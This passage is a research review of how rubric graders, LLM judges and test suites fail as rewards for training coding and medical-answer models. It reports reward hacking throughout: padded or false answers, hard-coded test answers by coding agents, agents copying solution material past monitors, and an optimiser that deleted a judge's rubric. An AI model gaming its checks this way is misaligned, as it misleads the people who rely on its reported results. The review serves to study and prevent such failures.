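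In the paper's proposed method, the policy first writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that a rubric-aware teacher assigns to each next word, then goes through the same kind of reinforcement learning. Only 1.7% of its answers contained suspicious phrases, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the baseline picked up the false claims from its teacher's answers, but they did not test this directly.

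In another baseline run, the teacher had no instruction to maximise the score, and the policy instead learned to write outlines of what an answer should contain. One outline included an instruction to provide a quantitative example but gave no example, and it earned 30 points out of 30. Regrading lowered this run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

### What the reward leaves out

Easy credit would do less harm if the reward also penalised the faults that came with it. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with their strong grader in medicine. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

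On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Overall quality fell by 1.02 points. The loss in overall quality was more than twice as large after training with the weak grader, so a better grader reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

The rubrics contained little to offset these losses. Criteria that require something to be present made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second group that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers also contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the rubrics left important faults unspecified, but they did not test this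 by training with rebalanced rubrics.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. Some of its medical training runs kept the criteria but changed how the reward combined them, and others changed the length or the weights. The table shows the scores on the separate physician-written criteria.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
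| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers about 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum with changed weights | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria, with credit only if the answer meets the whole group | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |

Neither shorter answers nor different weights made much difference. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. It also removed the incentive to name items without discussing them, since doing so now changed the reward by −0.3 points instead of +7.3. But in science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. Both explanations can be partly right, because grouping prevents high scores on some criteria from making up for low scores on others but can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

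Unlike many medical rubrics, code rubrics can include a criterion that the program returns the right result when it runs. But if a grader judges that criterion without running the program, its judgment is only as reliable as its guess about the result.

### How much error can training tolerate?

Every verifier makes some errors, but policies still learn. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the strongest evidence for this in code. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, rewarding it for the share of tests it passed. They deliberately corrupted the test results used for the reward, and measured the trained policy on 90 other problems with accurate tests.

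In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for a whole group with probability p. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage A in the group, so the expected advantage is

E[A′] = (1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

The expected signal is 60% as strong at p = 20% but still points in the right direction, and it disappears at 50%. The measured results were better than this suggests. The average test score stayed within one point of the noise-free score (0.890) at noise rates up to 20% and was about two points below it at 30%, but it dropped substantially at 40%. The problem set is small, so the true losses could be larger. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

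Flipping whole groups is an unusually mild form of noise. It either preserves the ranking within a group or reverses it completely, and a rubric grader rarely gets every program in a group wrong. Errors on individual programs did more harm. With 10% noise, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups flipped, 0.864 when each program's results flipped separately, and 0.854 when each test result flipped separately, compared with 0.900 without noise. The runs with separate flips had only two seeds each, so the exact differences are uncertain.

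These errors were also all random, drawn anew each time the policy returned to a problem. Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments don't model persistent blind spots. To see why this matters, suppose a grader gives full credit to a share s of correct outputs and a share fₖ of wrong outputs of type k, and no credit otherwise. Correct outputs earn the highest average reward only if s is larger than every fₖ. Reversing grades at random with probability p makes s = 1 − p and every fₖ = p, so the condition holds whenever p is below 50%. The reversed filter in the earlier example breaks the condition, however rare that mistake is at first.

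Even for a policy that meets the condition, training can make a wrong output more likely while correct outputs are still rare, if the grader accepts that output more often than the group average. This happened in Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. These models' errors can follow patterns that a policy can learn.

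| Verifier | Best test score | Final test score |
|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The untrained policy scored 0.487, so training with even the small judge improved it. But with that judge, the test score peaked at step 39 and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the results that really passed, but a larger share of the results the small judge predicted would pass actually failed. Each judge had only one training run, and the rewards came from training problems while the test scores came from other problems. One would expect reward hacking to produce this divergence, but the experiment doesn't identify what the policy exploited.

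## Measured gaps between rubric scores and working code

Other studies of code, like Plesner and colleagues' experiment with judges in place of tests, compare a grader's score with an independent check, such as a build, a set of tests or a person's verdict. Some train a policy on the grader, while others only apply the grader and the check to finished work. None of them tracks undeserved credit through training as closely as Mahmoud and colleagues did in medicine.

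### Web pages written for static judges

*The Verification Horizon* compares three graders as rewards for building web pages, tasks that have no test suite, unlike the software repairs in the same paper. Two of the graders, a visual judge and a hybrid one, are static and work from fixed screenshots and source code. The third, an interactive judge, grades a page after a browser has operated it. A planning model reads the page's structure and the rubric, then lists actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. The browser carries them out and records the screen, and the judge scores frames from the recording together with the source code.

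Under the static judges, the policy wrote more and more CSS (which sets a page's appearance) and JavaScript (which makes the page respond to the user), and the extra code raised its reward. Under the interactive judge, its output length stayed stable and its test scores were higher. The paper plots these results but doesn't state the size of either difference in its text.

The Qwen Team attributes the improvement to runtime evidence, because the interactive judge's reward depends on what the page does. That is plausible, but this judge also read the source code, so long code could still have raised its scores. The team doesn't explain how it graded the test pages. If it used the interactive judge, the policy trained with that judge had an advantage.

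The team attributes this to grader error, saying the static judges gave credit for code that did not improve the page. Partial credit may also have contributed. Under the published prompt for the static rubric judge, each checklist item earns 0 to 10 points, and a feature that exists but doesn't work earns 2 to 5. About 38% of the items concern function. If all items count equally, a page with every functional feature present but broken would score 7.1 out of 10, assuming 4 points for each functional item and 9 for each of the others.

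The same judge ranked eight models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 depending on the grading model. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons, a figure that may partly reflect how the team counted ties. The head-to-head figure matters more for training because reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task, so good average agreement with people may not be enough.

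The paper's appendix reports a repeatability test in which the interactive judge scored the same recordings five times. The ratings of two models on a 300-task benchmark had standard deviations of 8.5 and 11.4 points, while the models were about 40 points apart. Further fine-tuning on pages that this judge picked as the best of four raised a model's score in human evaluation from 78 to 84. The paper reports no equivalent run with a static judge.

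In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect with reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of websites, rather than with rubric graders. One reward model received only the code, and the other received only a recording of random clicks and typing on the finished site. Chi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B once with each, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested the resulting policies on 600 new prompts.

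With the code-only reward, 81.3% of the sites built successfully, compared with 88.5% with the interaction reward. The interaction-trained policy also wrote 35.7% less code. The code-only policy had more failures even though both runs penalised sites that did not build or display. Each policy scored higher on its own reward model, so a check outside both models was needed.

A better match with human taste is unlikely to explain the difference. The code-only model predicted people's choices correctly 69.7% of the time, and the interaction-only model reached 69.0% with its best recordings, which were more careful than the random ones used in training. As a grader, the code-only model erred by preferring long code. A successful build is a low standard, however, because a site can build without responding to any clicks.

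*WebCoder* (2026) rewards web pages with two scores, one from a judge model that grades a screenshot and one from a program that compares the page's pixels with those of a reference. In the paper's example of reproducing a page, both scores rank the two attempts in the same order. The judge gives the better attempt 1.0 for visual fidelity and the worse one 0.75, while the program gives them 0.920 and 0.659. One example can't show how often the scores agree, and matching pixels show only that a page looks right. For pages designed from scratch, the judge also scores functionality, again from a screenshot.

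### Broken games that look complete in the code

Chi and colleagues also tested how well judges recognise features that don't work. They collected 412 requirements, such as the player being able to stand on platforms, for 222 versions of browser games. The unmet requirements came from users' complaints, and the met ones from earlier complaints that the user had confirmed as fixed or had stopped raising. A language model extracted the requirements, and people checked them.

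| Judge | Broken requirements recognised | Working requirements recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects the code only | 63.0% | 91.0% |
| Also plays the game | 71.1% | 92.1% |

When a feature worked, a judge that only read the code did nearly as well as one that played the game. Most of the difference was on broken features, where a mistake can give credit for code that fails. The code-only judge missed 37% of the broken features, though some of these misses may be "unverifiable" answers, which the judges were allowed to give. Much of this grader error comes from missing evidence. For example, a collision rule can look sensible in the source and still let the player fall through the floor.

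The judge that played the game still missed 29% of the broken requirements. An agent may not reach the part of the game where a fault appears, or may reach it and not recognise the fault.

These errors also affected repairs. Chi and colleagues had an agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, fix the broken games in up to five attempts and judge its own work after each one. It repaired 55.4% of the broken requirements when it judged from the code alone and 75.5% when it could play the game. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, determined these final results by playing the games, and the advantage of letting Luna play remained when Sol judged from the code alone. Luna also overestimated its success more when it had only read the code. The experiment involved no training. With code-only judging, Luna had poorer feedback on what still needed fixing and was more likely to judge that it had finished.

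### Credit for code, execution and results

The largest gap between plausible code and correct results is in PaperBench, the paper-replication benchmark with separate criteria for code, execution and results. A code criterion measures only whether the source code appears to implement a method. The table gives the average percentage of credit that Starace and colleagues report for each type of criterion. All the scores in a row come from the same submissions.

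| Who attempted the replication | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, prevented from stopping early | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, the same, for 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| People with machine-learning PhD training, best of three attempts, three papers only | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

Preventing o1 from stopping early more than doubled its credit for code but did not improve its results. In that setup, it earned 24.4% of the available credit overall without matching a measurable share of the papers' findings. On the version of the benchmark that grades only code, it scored 43.4% in the same setup.

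These are evaluation scores, and nobody trained the agents on them. The agents date from early 2025 or before, so the gap may be much smaller for current agents. If a developer used such a rubric as a reward, the code criteria might largely determine which attempts training reinforced.

The main cause is partial credit, which Starace and colleagues included so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. Most of the credited code could still have been correct, because a result can match only if every component works and the whole experiment runs, so one missing piece can lose all the credit for that result. A submission without the required script for running everything scores zero on execution and results, however good its code is. The scripts that agents wrote ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of an allowed 12 hours, which suggests that many never attempted the full experiments.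 Even the human participants earned eight times as much credit for code as for results.

Grader error probably adds to the gap. Starace and colleagues compared the grading model, o3-mini, with human graders using F1, which equals 1 for perfect grading and falls when the grader misses a criterion that was met or credits one that wasn't. o3-mini scored 0.94 on results and 0.82 on execution, but only 0.72 on the code criteria, which supplied nearly all the agents' credit.

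### Approved programs that cannot run

Some faults can be detected without an experiment. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) studied answers to 421 short Python problems from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original model, one trained with rewards from tests, and one trained with rewards from a judge model. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, read the problem, a reference solution and the answer, then gave a single verdict of correct or incorrect. This verdict is simpler than a rubric, but it requires the same kind of reading.

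When Fetanat generated new answers from the released models, about two-thirds of those from both trained versions were not valid Python. Nearly all of the judge-trained model's invalid answers contained an unmatched closing bracket, which prevents the program from starting. The judge still approved 60.6% of that model's invalid answers, compared with 83.4% of its valid ones. Of the answers it approved from this model, 59.5% could not run.

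The table shows the percentage of problems on which at least one of 128 answers succeeded and the percentage of single answers that were valid Python.

| Model | Valid answers | Judge approves | Judge approves and code is valid | Tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 44.2 |
| Trained on tests | 37.0 | 95.3 | 66.3 | 30.2 |
| Trained on the judge | 33.1 | 96.4 | 66.5 | 28.3 |

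Allowing many attempts makes the judge's mistakes harder to see, because a problem counts as solved if the judge approves at least one answer. With one attempt per problem, the judge scored the original model 16 points above the judge-trained one. With 128 attempts, the judge's scores for the two models differed by 0.7 points, while their test scores still differed by 15.9 points.

The study doesn't support reading the judge-trained model's result, 96.4% against 28.3%, as reward hacking. The model trained on tests had almost the same fault. Among the answers saved from the original study, fewer than 1% from either trained model were invalid. Something may have gone wrong when the models were released or loaded, but Fetanat does not identify the cause.

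The test scores also overstate the gap. About 60% of the problems come from MBPP, a benchmark whose prompts omit the function name that its tests expect, so a correct function with another name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the original model's score on MBPP rose from 12.5% to 79.4%. Using that result would raise the model's overall score in the table from 44.2% to about 85% and remove most of the gap between its test score and the judge's score.

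The judge approved invalid Python, which is clearly a grader error regardless of the naming problem. In a controlled check, Fetanat added extra brackets to between roughly 10% and 60% of the original model's answers, and the judge's score with 32 attempts changed by at most 0.24 points. Since the judge approved valid code somewhat more often than invalid code, training with it should still discourage the extra brackets, but only weakly. A syntax check catches every such case without running the program, though it doesn't show whether valid code is correct.

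### Scores that rose through wording

A grader can also mislead a system that improves by rewriting its own instructions rather than changing the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several such systems in commercial use. A model rewrites an agent's prompt, the agent repeats its task, and the system keeps the new prompt if the judge's score improves.

In one case, the judge compared the agent's explanations of defects with those of human reviewers. Because certain standard terms scored well, the optimising model instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at identifying defects did not change. The judge had wrongly accepted the expected vocabulary as evidence of sound reasoning.

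This kind of judge comes from Wahi's work on legal and commercial documents, so the case is evidence about code only by analogy. The size of the jump is also uncertain, because Wahi gives no precision figures and most of the test suites have fewer than 20 cases. No single total below 20 can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two rates probably cover different sets of cases.

Wahi's evidence on code concerns a judge that rated software repositories from 1 to 5. Experts had rated some of the same repositories, and the paper describes three that the judge overrated:

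- A service kept allocating memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash it. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style. The expert gave it 1.
- An interface component never closed the event subscriptions it opened. The judge gave it 4 overall and the expert gave it 2.
- A library contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive.

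The library is a good example of superficial compliance. It had the structure a grader would look for when scoring error handling, but that structure hid failures instead of dealing with them. These cases of grader error were selected, so they don't show how often graders err. The independent check was also done by an expert who read the code but didn't run it.

More detailed instructions did not help this judge much. Wahi tried six versions of its prompt on 54 repositories, including rules that capped the score for memory leaks and unclosed subscriptions. Exact agreement with the reference ratings stayed between 42.6% and 46.3% for the first five versions. The sixth version had the judge write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%, five more repositories than with the fifth. Only 15 of the 54 reference ratings came directly from people, and a model adjusted to match those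 15 supplied the rest.

In an early version of the system, the optimising model improved the judge's measured accuracy by deleting its rubric. The judge's replies then lacked the expected scores, so the evaluation program silently recorded every score as 3. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty rubric as the best. The fault was in the software around the judge rather than in the judge's verdicts, and a person found it only by inspecting the result.

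### Rubrics added to a test reward

Adding rubric credit can also fail to help when the reward already includes tests. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 12,000 programming problems with three rewards. The baseline used DAPO with unit tests. The second run added a rubric score for the whole response, following Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards*. The third used the same rubrics but assigned each criterion's credit to the step it concerned, and calculated the advantage from the tests separately.

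A language model wrote the rubrics after comparing correct and failed solutions to each problem. The independent check was the pass rate on four other sets of programming problems.

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.9 | 80.5 | 68.8 | 12.6 |
| Tests | 40.1 | 87.8 | 77.3 | 30.7 |
| Tests and whole-response rubric | 40.9 | 87.8 | 75.1 | 29.5 |
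| Tests and step-wise rubric | 41.9 | 88.0 | 76.6 | 30.7 |

Compared with tests alone, the whole-response rubric lowered the pass rate by 2.1 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on TACO, raised it by 0.9 on LiveCodeBench, and made no difference on HumanEval+. The average over the four sets was 58.3% with the rubric and 59.0% with tests alone. The paper reports no error ranges, and differences this small could be due to chance, but the results still count against the idea that more detailed feedback automatically produces better programs. In mathematics, the same kind of rubric raised the model's average accuracy from 67.3% to 69.0%.

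Xie and colleagues argue that a single score for the whole response gives good and bad steps the same credit. In 1,000 mathematics solutions, they found that 18.2% of the steps in responses with correct answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in responses with wrong answers were correct. Giving every step the same credit may explain why the whole-response rubric did worse than the step-wise one on all four sets, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. It can't explain why the whole-response rubric also did worse than tests alone on two of them, since a test result is also a single score for the whole response.

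Another explanation in the paper is that the rubric rewards visible effort, such as checking and correcting earlier work. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the policy trained with the whole-response rubric averaged 25.4 self-correction phrases per answer, compared with 0.9 for the untrained model and 14.8 for the policy trained with the step-wise rubric. Many of its answers repeated the same steps, and these were right only 24.2% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the others. But this looping, which the paper defines to include repeated headings and paragraphs, was more common before training (56.8% of answers) than after (48.1%). The paper doesn't report these measurements for code.

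Grader error is another possible cause. The rubric grader was GPT-OSS-20B, which was well behind the best graders on the coding trajectories in RuVerBench. Partial credit could also be the cause, because good marks for method may have offset failed tests. In Han and colleagues' SWE-TRACE, passing attempts always outrank failing ones, so this can't happen, and the rubric did improve results. But the two studies also used different tasks and graders, so comparing them doesn't settle which cause was responsible.

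## Where rubric graders agree with tests, and where tests are wrong

When a rubric and a test suite disagree, either one may be wrong. Some graders that don't run any code agree with tests most of the time, and one trained a coding agent about as well as tests did on several benchmarks. Tests also accept some broken programs and reject some working ones.

### Choosing among finished patches

The best evidence for static rubric graders comes from Raghavendra and colleagues. They had two Qwen models each write 16 patches for every task in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then explored each repository, without access to the hidden tests or the reference patch, and wrote a rubric. The rubric covered whether the patch edited the right places, met the issue's requirements, left tests and unrelated code intact, and should behave correctly at run time. GPT-5 graded each patch by reading it,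 and the highest-scoring patch became the answer.

The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the chosen patch passed the project's own tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 39.6 | 22.6 |
| Running tests written by Claude | 49.0 | 33.6 |
| Similarity to a patch written by Claude | 49.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5's direct verdict on the patch | 50.2 | 37.1 |
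| Rubric | 54.2 | 40.6 |
| Best possible choice | 65.6 | 51.4 |

The rubric beat the best alternative by 4.0 points for one model and 3.5 for the other. With 500 tasks, sampling error on each figure is about 2.2 points, so the lead is modest. When at least one of the 16 patches worked, the rubric picked a working one 83% of the time for the first model and 79% for the second. It also did better than tests written by the same Claude model and cost less (about $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52).

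The quality of the rubric mattered more than the strength of the grader. On the first model's patches, the score was only about 43% with rubrics written by Qwen3-32B, but still 52.6% when the smaller GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as grader. When Claude wrote rubrics from the issue without exploring the repository, the scores fell by 1.4 and 4.0 points.

Rubric scores also agreed well with test results across all of Qwen3-32B's patches. Raghavendra and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. The rubric's AUC was 0.886, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Passing patches typically scored between 0.85 and 1.0, and failing ones often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. Failing patches still did well on the criteria about leaving tests and unrelated code intact, which a patch can meet without fixing anything.

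Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches on 100 tasks that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It classified the other 46% as unhelpful, for example because they demanded one particular fix or repeated another criterion. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so this is not an independent check.

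In one of the useful cases, the rubric revealed that a patch had passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. Users of the plotting library Matplotlib had reported a crash when they saved a figure containing a small inset plot. The patch avoided the crash by returning a box of zero size whenever the program lacked the information to place the inset. But the layout then ignored the inset, so the saved figure no longer placed it correctly. The patch lost points because the rubric required the fix to preserve the inset's size and position.

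The rubrics also took points off correct patches. The human-written reference patches, which all pass the tests, averaged only 0.82 under Claude's rubrics. They lost points most often on criteria about which files and places to edit, a weakness that Gerek and colleagues also found in their own repository-based rubrics.

None of these experiments trained a model on the rubric. The models that wrote the patches had never received a rubric reward, so they had no chance to learn which criteria were easy to satisfy. Selection also depends only on the top-scoring patch, whereas GRPO uses the score of every patch in a group. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training to future work and name reward hacking as one of the difficulties.

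### Training on a grader that runs nothing

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a policy on a static grader, though not a rubric grader. They used about 100,000 trajectories labelled by test results to train a 30-billion-parameter model to answer YES or NO to whether an agent had resolved an issue. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The grader reads the whole trajectory, including tool outputs, so it can often read the results of tests that the agent ran itself.

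They then trained agents from the same starting model with different rewards. The combined reward was 1 + s if the patch passed the tests, s if the agent finished but failed them, and −0.5 + s if it did not finish. Since s lies between 0 and 1, a failing attempt could never score higher than a passing one, as in Han and colleagues' SWE-TRACE.

On SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward led to 54.8% of issues resolved, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The grader alone led to faster early progress but a weaker final result than the combination. The table gives results on four other benchmarks, in percent.

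| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and grader | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Grader alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| A weaker grader alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On these benchmarks, the grader alone did about as well as tests alone. Shum and colleagues give no error ranges for the training runs, but the result is still evidence that a reward doesn't have to come from running the code. The grader did depend on execution indirectly, because its training labels came from tests.

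The weaker grader in the last row was about as good at picking the best attempt, yet it trained a much worse policy. An earlier pair of graders showed the same pattern. Using grader A to choose among finished attempts raised the share of resolved issues by 4.7 points, and using grader B raised it by 4.5. When the graders were used as rewards, A produced steady improvement, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

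For example, suppose two attempts in a group pass the tests and two fail, and each grader gives its highest score to a passing attempt.

| Attempt | Careful grader: score (advantage) | Erratic grader: score (advantage) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.9 (+1.13) | 0.9 (+0.88) |
| Passes | 0.8 (+0.85) | 0.1 (−1.69) |
| Fails | 0.2 (−0.85) | 0.8 (+0.56) |
| Fails | 0.1 (−1.13) | 0.7 (+0.24) |

Both graders select a working patch. In training, however, the erratic grader reinforces both failing attempts and strongly discourages one that works.

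Two measures separated A from B. A's AUC was higher by 0.095, and its calibration error was about a third as large. A grader is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the attempts that it scores at 0.7 are correct. To measure the error, Shum and colleagues sorted attempts into ten bins by score and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of attempts in the bin) × |share correct in the bin − average score in the bin|

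If a grader gives 0.9 to 100 attempts and only 60 are correct, the gap in that bin is 0.3.

It isn't clear how much calibration mattered by itself, because A and B differed on both measures and in their training data. A uniform calibration error, such as adding 0.2 to every score or halving them all, would leave every advantage unchanged in the grader-only runs, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. When Shum and colleagues derived the harm caused by poor calibration, they used a simpler algorithm without this step. Their AUC also pools attempts from all 500 tasks, so a grader could score well on it by recognising easy tasks, but training needs a correct ranking of attempts at the same task.

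The rubric's success at choosing patches in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't show that it would work as a reward, although its AUC of 0.886 is encouraging.

### Passing the tests through a shortcut

Test rewards depend on the final patch, not on how the agent obtained it. Before the software-repair experiments in *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team blocked several known ways of finding the original fix. Agents still retrieved solution material in 4.3% of recorded attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall.

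The team then trained a model with a monitor that examined each trajectory and penalised suspicious shortcuts. An automated reviewer regularly inspected new trajectories and added recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table shows results for this model and for one trained without the monitor, averaged over three benchmarks. The first row is the sum of the other two.

| Attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
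|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Passed after a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The monitored model's test pass rate was 7.7 points lower than the unmonitored model's, but its rate of clean passes, meaning passes without flagged shortcuts, was 20.3 points higher. In the unmonitored run, the test pass rate could stay high late in training even as the rate of clean passes fell sharply.

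"Clean" means only that the monitor found nothing, and the policy had trained against that monitor, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts it doesn't detect. A flagged pass may still be correct code, since a copied fix usually works, but the problem is that the agent is rewarded for finding an answer instead of producing one. A grader that reads only the patch would miss this too, but one that reads the trajectory might not. Running the work therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking, although it held up better than static judging in the same team's web-page experiments.

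### Tests that accept wrong code

Even without shortcuts, a wrong patch can pass because no test covers its mistake. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the test suites of SWE-bench Verified by adding tests for code that the existing ones did not reach, then generating plausible but wrong patches to find further gaps. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

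*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a similar rate for a different set of patches. For 26.8% of the patches that had passed the whole test suite, a model managed to write a test that the patch failed and the reference patch passed. Such a test proves that the two patches behave differently, but it proves the failing patch wrong only if the task requires the reference patch's behavior.

These studies concern evaluation, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how weak tests affect training, and fixed the main comparisons and criteria before the runs. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems, with five seeds for each of two rewards. One reward required the program to pass the problem's original tests, about three on average, and the other required it to pass a separate set of about 105. Zhang then used larger test sets to evaluate both versions of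 the model on new problems.

After 400 steps, the model trained on the weak tests had received 8.37 points more reward but scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems (90% interval from 0.74 lower to 0.42 higher). The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made many of the same mistakes. Zhang therefore concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors rather than introducing new ones.

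This result fits poorly with the argument that systematic errors are much more harmful than random ones, because a test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. One possible explanation is that a wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so the reward doesn't favor it. A rubric grader can give the wrong program a higher reward, as with Program A in the slope example. The gaps in a test suite also differ from problem to problem, while a rubric grader's bias toward a certain style can apply to every task. But the experiment covers only small models, short problems and a few hundred steps. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so those programs received all the positive advantage.

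Developers can estimate in advance how often tests will reward incorrect programs. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per problem and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the larger set. This share predicted which problems would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. False positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the problems flagged this way and 2.1% on the others.

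Zhang then checked all 2,821 false positives from the main runs. Only 47.6% contained code that was definitely wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed because the larger test set rejected acceptable code, used inputs the task excludes, or expected a different convention, or because the program hit a resource limit.

Static graders may help find the real errors. In an exploratory test on programs by two other small models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the code without running it and separated wrong programs that had passed the weak tests from correct ones with AUCs of about 0.96 and 0.89. When two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, graded their own and each other's programs, the AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.64. The sets of programs differed in more than the models that wrote them, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of ability on detection,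 but it suggests that a static grader may miss more false positives as the policy gets stronger.

### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also require something that isn't in the task description. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because they were written to check one specific change, not every valid solution. *The Verification Horizon* describes tests for functions unrelated to the task and tests that require the output to reproduce a spelling mistake.

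The Qwen Team built an agent to find tasks with faulty tests. When the team removed these tasks from training, results improved on two benchmarks and stayed about the same on a third. Faulty tests were much more common among tasks that the policy never solved. So when every attempt in a group fails and only the rubric separates them, the tests are also more likely to be wrong.

Faulty tests can also encourage cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, including nine whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's rules. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers to the tests on four of these nine problems but on only one of the other 145. Anthropic's Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the other 145. Nine problems are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but on some of them an honest solution had almost no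 chance of passing.

Adding tests can introduce the same fault. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to behavior specific to the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejected patches.

### Partial credit from tests

A test suite can also give partial credit by rewarding the share of tests passed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this with an all-or-nothing reward in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They used GRPO and RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved with one attempt and with 16.

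| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, partial credit | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the main GRPO run but didn't reliably improve the final result. With 16 attempts, it did worse than the all-or-nothing reward in every row. Giving harder tests more weight, or switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of training, brought no clear gain over using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

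The reason seems to be that a program can pass many tests without being close to correct. One task asked for the product of all numbers in a grid except one, modulo a fixed number. A program that multiplied everything into one enormous number and then divided passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program used a better method and needed only a minor fix, but it passed fewer tests. Partial credit therefore reinforced the first program and discouraged the second.

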